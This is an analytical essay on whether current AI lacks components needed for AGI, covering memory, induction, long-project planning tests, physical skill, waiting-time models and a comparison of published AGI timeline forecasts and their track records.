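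They are optimistic about the other gaps partly because scores were rising quickly, unlike those for memory storage. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%.

Notes are probably enough for a model to retain facts and instructions. They are less promising for skills that people can't put into words, such as an experienced editor's ability to recognise a bad sentence. Better software may therefore close part of this gap, but the rest may need a new way to update a model without damaging what it has learned.

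ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. Recent models do this well, but the lessons need to last only until the game ends.

### Learning from few examples

People can often work out a rule from a few cases, an ability psychologists call induction. GPT-5 received 2 of the 4 points for induction. It received no points for adaptation, which is illustrated by a card-sorting test where the only feedback is whether each choice was right.

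Khoja and Hiscott think models' trouble with induction came mostly from poor visual perception. On a standard test with patterns of shapes, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description of each puzzle instead of the picture, and with descriptions they beat most people. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle also made models do worse, although its logic stayed the same.

Poor image recognition can't explain a result from November 2026, because the test used only text. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents a set of simulated experiments that includes a game about groups of three numbers. The model proposes a group, learns whether it fits a hidden rule, and eventually has to name the rule. The answer counts only if it classifies all 1,000 possible groups correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the rule in 8 of 16 games at the first of three advanced levels, 7 of 16 at the second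 and 4 of 16 at the third. A program that Lorup calls the oracle found it in 14 of 16 at each level.

The oracle, however, keeps track of every rule that still fits the evidence and picks the test that best separates them, which few people could do in their heads. When Peter Wason gave people a similar puzzle in 1960, most of them announced a wrong rule before finding the right one. The results show that Sol could improve, but not that people would do better.

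More training seems to help. Lorup reports that reinforcement learning raised a small model's success on new cases of one kind of laboratory problem from 22% to 72%. The model had practised on the same kind of problem, so the result doesn't show that it got better at finding rules in general.

Sceptics can make a stronger case from training itself. A teenager has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while a recent language model may have trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, and starts with what evolution supplied. But a method that needs so much data may not get far in a field that has produced very little. Learning from as little text as a person does might take a new learning algorithm, whereas guessing better from a few examples in a prompt may need only more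 varied training.

### Planning over long projects

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for planning. But planning was worth only one point, and their example was planning a two-week trip. A project that takes months also requires someone to remember early decisions, notice when they matter again, and save money or time for later stages.

Lorup tested a small version of this with what he calls campaigns. In one, a model has to trace an outbreak through eight rounds of tests on pooled samples. It has to give a final answer at each stage before moving on, and one wrong answer fails the whole campaign. The stages share a fixed number of experiments, too few to solve each one from scratch. In the longest campaigns of the main test, older results disappear from view, so the model has to copy what it will need into a notebook.

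| Campaign | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Five stages | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Eight or more stages | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The loss of old results is a more likely explanation for Sol's performance than small errors adding up. If Sol had the same chance of success at every stage, finishing 8 of 14 eight-stage campaigns would imply a chance of about 93% per stage. It would then finish a five-stage campaign about 70% of the time, and its chance of finishing all 14 five-stage campaigns would be below 1%. Lorup notes that the individual stages aren't harder in the longest campaigns.

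Lorup then made trial campaigns to find ones that would defeat Sol. In one with 20 batches of coins, some of them counterfeit, Sol succeeded once in eight tries, while the oracle succeeded every time. In another with a chain of 16 hidden laws, Sol failed all eight times, while the oracle succeeded six times. Because Lorup was looking for Sol's limits, these results don't show how it would do on a typical long task. But making single questions more complicated barely affected Sol, which solved 45 of 48 of them.

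Lorup examined 32 of Sol's failures in long campaigns. Sol had used up its experiments in all of them, and in 29 it had left space in its notebook. It repeated experiments to recover facts it had lost, or recorded early measurements too roughly to answer later questions.

Better software could fix much of this by saving every result, which Lorup's rules deliberately prevented. But a real project produces too much material to reread before each decision, so the system still has to judge what will matter later. Sol had room for more notes and didn't use it, which suggests poor judgement about what to keep. Developers might train this judgement by rewarding models for finishing long projects, but each attempt would take a long time and give only one result to learn from. These experiments don't show that better judgement requires a new algorithm.

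### Physical skill

Physical skill means controlling a body well enough to act in the world, for example by catching a ball or threading a needle. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd mentions making a sandwich as something today's frontier models can't do.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical movement because they want to measure a mind rather than its sensors and motors. Burnell and colleagues include movement among the things a system can produce, but haven't scored any real system on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that gripping something with five fingers takes intelligence too. Leaving movement out of a score is a choice to give it a weight of zero.

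A related ability, judging whether events in a video are physically possible, does have a test. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on it, but that result is too old to be good evidence about current systems. They expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. Yann LeCun has argued that AI may need more fundamental advances to understand the physical world, and he intends his alternative designs to supply them.

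For physical skills, a shortage of data may be as much of an obstacle as algorithms. Language models could be trained on billions of pages that people had already written, but nobody has written down the muscle commands for buttering bread. Developers have to collect such data from robots as they move, or try to get it from video and simulations.

If AGI covers only intellectual tasks, a system could qualify without being able to make the sandwich. It would still fall short of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", which does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

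## From missing components to dates

Even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs components nobody has built, we can't predict a date without knowing how many there are, how hard each one is to build, whether researchers can work on them at the same time, and how fast research moves.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including continual learning, learning from video, and data efficiency. It says that AGI won't arrive until all six are solved, and that nobody can easily predict when that will be. In AI Frontiers, Khoja and Hiscott also assessed the gaps one by one, but judged them all tractable. Continual learning is on both lists, so the disagreement is largely about how long the same work will take. The essay also claims that language models have made no progress on any of its six problems, including generalisation.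 That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on games it had never seen.

### Three missing components

Imagine that exactly three components are missing and that each takes five years to find, on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the chance of finding one in the coming year stays the same however long people have already searched. The waits then follow an exponential distribution:

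P(found within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/5)

This gives an 18% chance in any one year and 63% over five years.

If each component builds on the one before, researchers have to find them one after another. The average waits add up to 15 years, and the chance of having all three within five years is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%.

If researchers can pursue all three at once, the wait for AGI is only as long as the slowest one takes. The average wait is then 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2 years, and the chance of finishing all three within five years is 0.63³, or 25%.

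AI might also speed up the research. The lower half of the table shows the results if it halves every wait. The last column includes a 30% chance that the sceptics are wrong and nothing is missing, which is treated as arrival within five years. For three components pursued together, the chance becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or about 48%.

| How researchers find the components | Average total wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance with 30% credence that nothing is missing |
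|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, 5 years each | 15 years | 8% | 36% |
| Together, 5 years each | 9.2 years | 25% | 48% |
| One after another, 2.5 years each | 7.5 years | 32% | 53% |
| Together, 2.5 years each | 4.6 years | 65% | 75% |

These numbers only illustrate how the assumptions interact, since nobody has counted the missing components or knows how long one takes to find. But two people who agree that three components are missing could put the chance of AGI within five years at very different levels, one at 8% and the other at 65%.

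The number of components can matter less than their difficulty. Doubling the number from three to six, all pursued together, raises the average wait only from 9.2 years to about 12. But if two components take a year each and the third takes thirty, the average wait is about 30 years.

The model also assumes that finding one component doesn't help find the others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached its low figure by multiplying the probabilities of many required steps. This method produces small numbers, since ten steps with a 60% chance each leave only 0.6%. A commenter objected that many of the steps tend to happen together. For example, a world that produces far more chips and power is also more likely to have cheap AI. In the three-component model, if a single discovery supplied all three, the chance of having them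 within five years would be 63%. This is plausible, because language models learned to translate, program and do arithmetic from one method of training.

### How much AI might speed up research

Halving every wait is a strong assumption. Some experts expect automating AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Because of this disagreement, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey, described in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

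One reason for doubt is that speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it twenty times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/20, or 62%, of its former time, so it goes only about 1.6 times faster. To halve the waits, AI would also have to speed up choosing or running experiments.

### Forecasters who expect new ideas to be necessary

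Yann LeCun, whose alternative design has six modules, thinks AI may need more fundamental advances. Gary Marcus wrote in a 2022 Scientific American article that the field was stuck on the old problems of reliability and coping with unusual circumstances, and needed basic research more than bigger systems. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has put AGI a decade away because he thinks current agents are not close to general capability, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). So people who agree that something is missing can still disagree about whether AGI is one decade away or several.

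Many researchers share the premise. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The answer depends on what counts as a current approach, since reasoning models were only months old at the time and a respondent could have considered them either a current approach or a new one.

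A smaller survey from October 2026 shows why this belief doesn't settle the date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% said current methods are enough. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have said both this and that a breakthrough is needed. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers expect the missing ideas to come soon.

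### Forecasters who extrapolate

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, makes forecasts by extending measured trends rather than counting missing components. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

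Their simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

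log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but considers this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 in an internal survey, which may be too high. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by about a year. The growth rate matters more, since a doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030.

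Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose the inputs themselves. They acknowledge in the fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

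An Automated Coder also needn't be AGI, because a company could hand over all its programming to a system that still couldn't learn a new job. The group has a separate milestone closer to AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Dates and definitions

Forecasts of AGI use such different definitions that their dates can't be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a large panel. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers a survey of 1,580 researchers that the group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) examines a prediction by the investor Nathan Benaich in his annual State of AI Report.

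| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | The Automated Coder, if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
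| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Expert median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The dates in the two AI Impacts rows are 56 years apart. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so most of the difference must come from how respondents react to the wording. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. They also suspect that the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used for the sample.

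The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast is a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the panel's medians come from separate answers. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

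The condition on the AI Futures forecasts has the opposite effect, because the real dates would be later if a government or company slowed development. The three forecasters also differ in how unsure they are. Kokotajlo's central 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, while Eli Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070, which allows for the possibility that AI still lacks something hard to build.

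Some public forecasts are even more aggressive. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027.

### Time horizons

A time horizon measures AI by the work it completes. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. People can agree on this number even if they disagree about whether the model reasons or retrieves its answers.

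The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. Their forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of the year, and then only about once every three years. Medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, but these two make sense together only if progress is about to slow sharply.

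The tasks are a narrow sample, since they are all in software and all defined in advance. An 80% success rate is also too low for much real work. If failures were spread evenly over time, a model with an 80% horizon of 186 minutes would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 8 minutes.

Nobody also knows how long the horizon has to be before AI can replace a programmer. Lifland and colleagues call this a "huge" weakness of the method, and doubt whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up, and that the answer can change the forecast a lot.

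A missing component might not affect the trend until late. A model without lasting memory can finish a three-hour task because everything it needs fits in one session, but the same gap could be crippling in a job that lasts three months. The horizon could therefore keep doubling for years and then stall, or it could keep growing if software that saves notes makes up for the missing memory. A smooth trend so far is compatible with both outcomes.

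### A few large insights or many small pieces

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated a similar question on Hanson's blog. Yudkowsky thought intelligence might rest on a few deep insights, so a single project could find the last one, and its system could then improve its own design and surpass all others within weeks or less. Hanson thought a capable mind is mostly a large collection of useful pieces. Many groups would build and share them, so no project would get far ahead.

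Yudkowsky and Hanson drew different lessons from human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that human brains differ fairly little from those of chimpanzees, yet only people have built rockets, so a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Hanson suggested in an essay on Overcoming Bias that our ancestors had collected enough mental tools, or refined them enough, to copy one another's behaviour reliably. Culture could then improve far faster than genes. On this account, abilities began to grow faster but didn't jump all at once. Hanson therefore allows for important thresholds even if a mind has many small parts.

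The waiting-time model shows how the two views differ. In each row below, the pieces have to come one after another and the total wait averages 15 years.

| Missing pieces | Average wait for each | Chance of finishing within 5 years | Chance of taking over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 5 years | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 8 weeks | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If one insight is missing, AGI could come next year or not for half a century, and there may be little warning. If a hundred pieces are missing, delays and lucky finds average out, and observers can see progress as it happens.

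This creates a difficulty for the four-premise argument. If general intelligence needs dozens of separate systems, as its defenders say, AI should improve fairly steadily as developers add them, and extrapolating past progress is a sensible way to forecast. A sceptic who distrusts trends would do better to claim that one or two hard insights are missing. But then they can't be confident that AGI is far off, because a single insight could come at any time.

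The history of language models gives some support to both men. One general method of training produced a wide range of abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But those abilities took years of added data, computing power and engineering at several competing companies, and none of the companies has pulled far ahead of the others within weeks.

### How past predictions have done

Several sceptical predictions have held up poorly. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic. Four years later, a language model solved a problem that Erdős had posed in 1946. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus's complaint about reliability has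 held up better, and his estimate that human-level AI was "decades away" can't be tested yet.

Professional forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

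Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd thinks OpenAI has probably solved one already with its Navier–Stokes proof, but he notes that checking the proof could take several years, so both forecasts are still open.

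Todd's scoring covers only 18 months, and his examples aren't independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he says many forecasters, himself included, gave too much weight to the chance that it would slow down again. A forecaster who made that one mistake would have guessed too low on nearly every test.

Confident predictions of when AGI will arrive have been failing for even longer. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky predicted AGI in "three to eight years", a period that ended in 1978. Elon Musk predicted it by 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026.

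AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. Todd judges company leaders more favourably, and thinks that what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to eighteen.

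The *AI 2027* scenario was detailed enough for its creators to grade. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they estimated real progress was about two-thirds as fast as they had described. By August they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. When they wrote the scenario, their computer model forecast a superhuman programmer in December 2028. Lifland had guessed 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and now thinks his guess looks closer.

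Sceptics and forecasting panels mostly underestimated test scores, while the confident predictions that failed were mostly about whole jobs or general intelligence. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. We would see this if AI had mastered the parts of jobs that are easy to test but could not yet do the rest, or if the systems were nearly good enough and businesses were slow to adopt them.

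Vague predictions can't be counted in this record. Lee points out that the State of AI Report graded its previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and has promised that when a prediction has several conditions, it will be judged on all of them. The report's "AGI 2027" prediction has no conditions to check.
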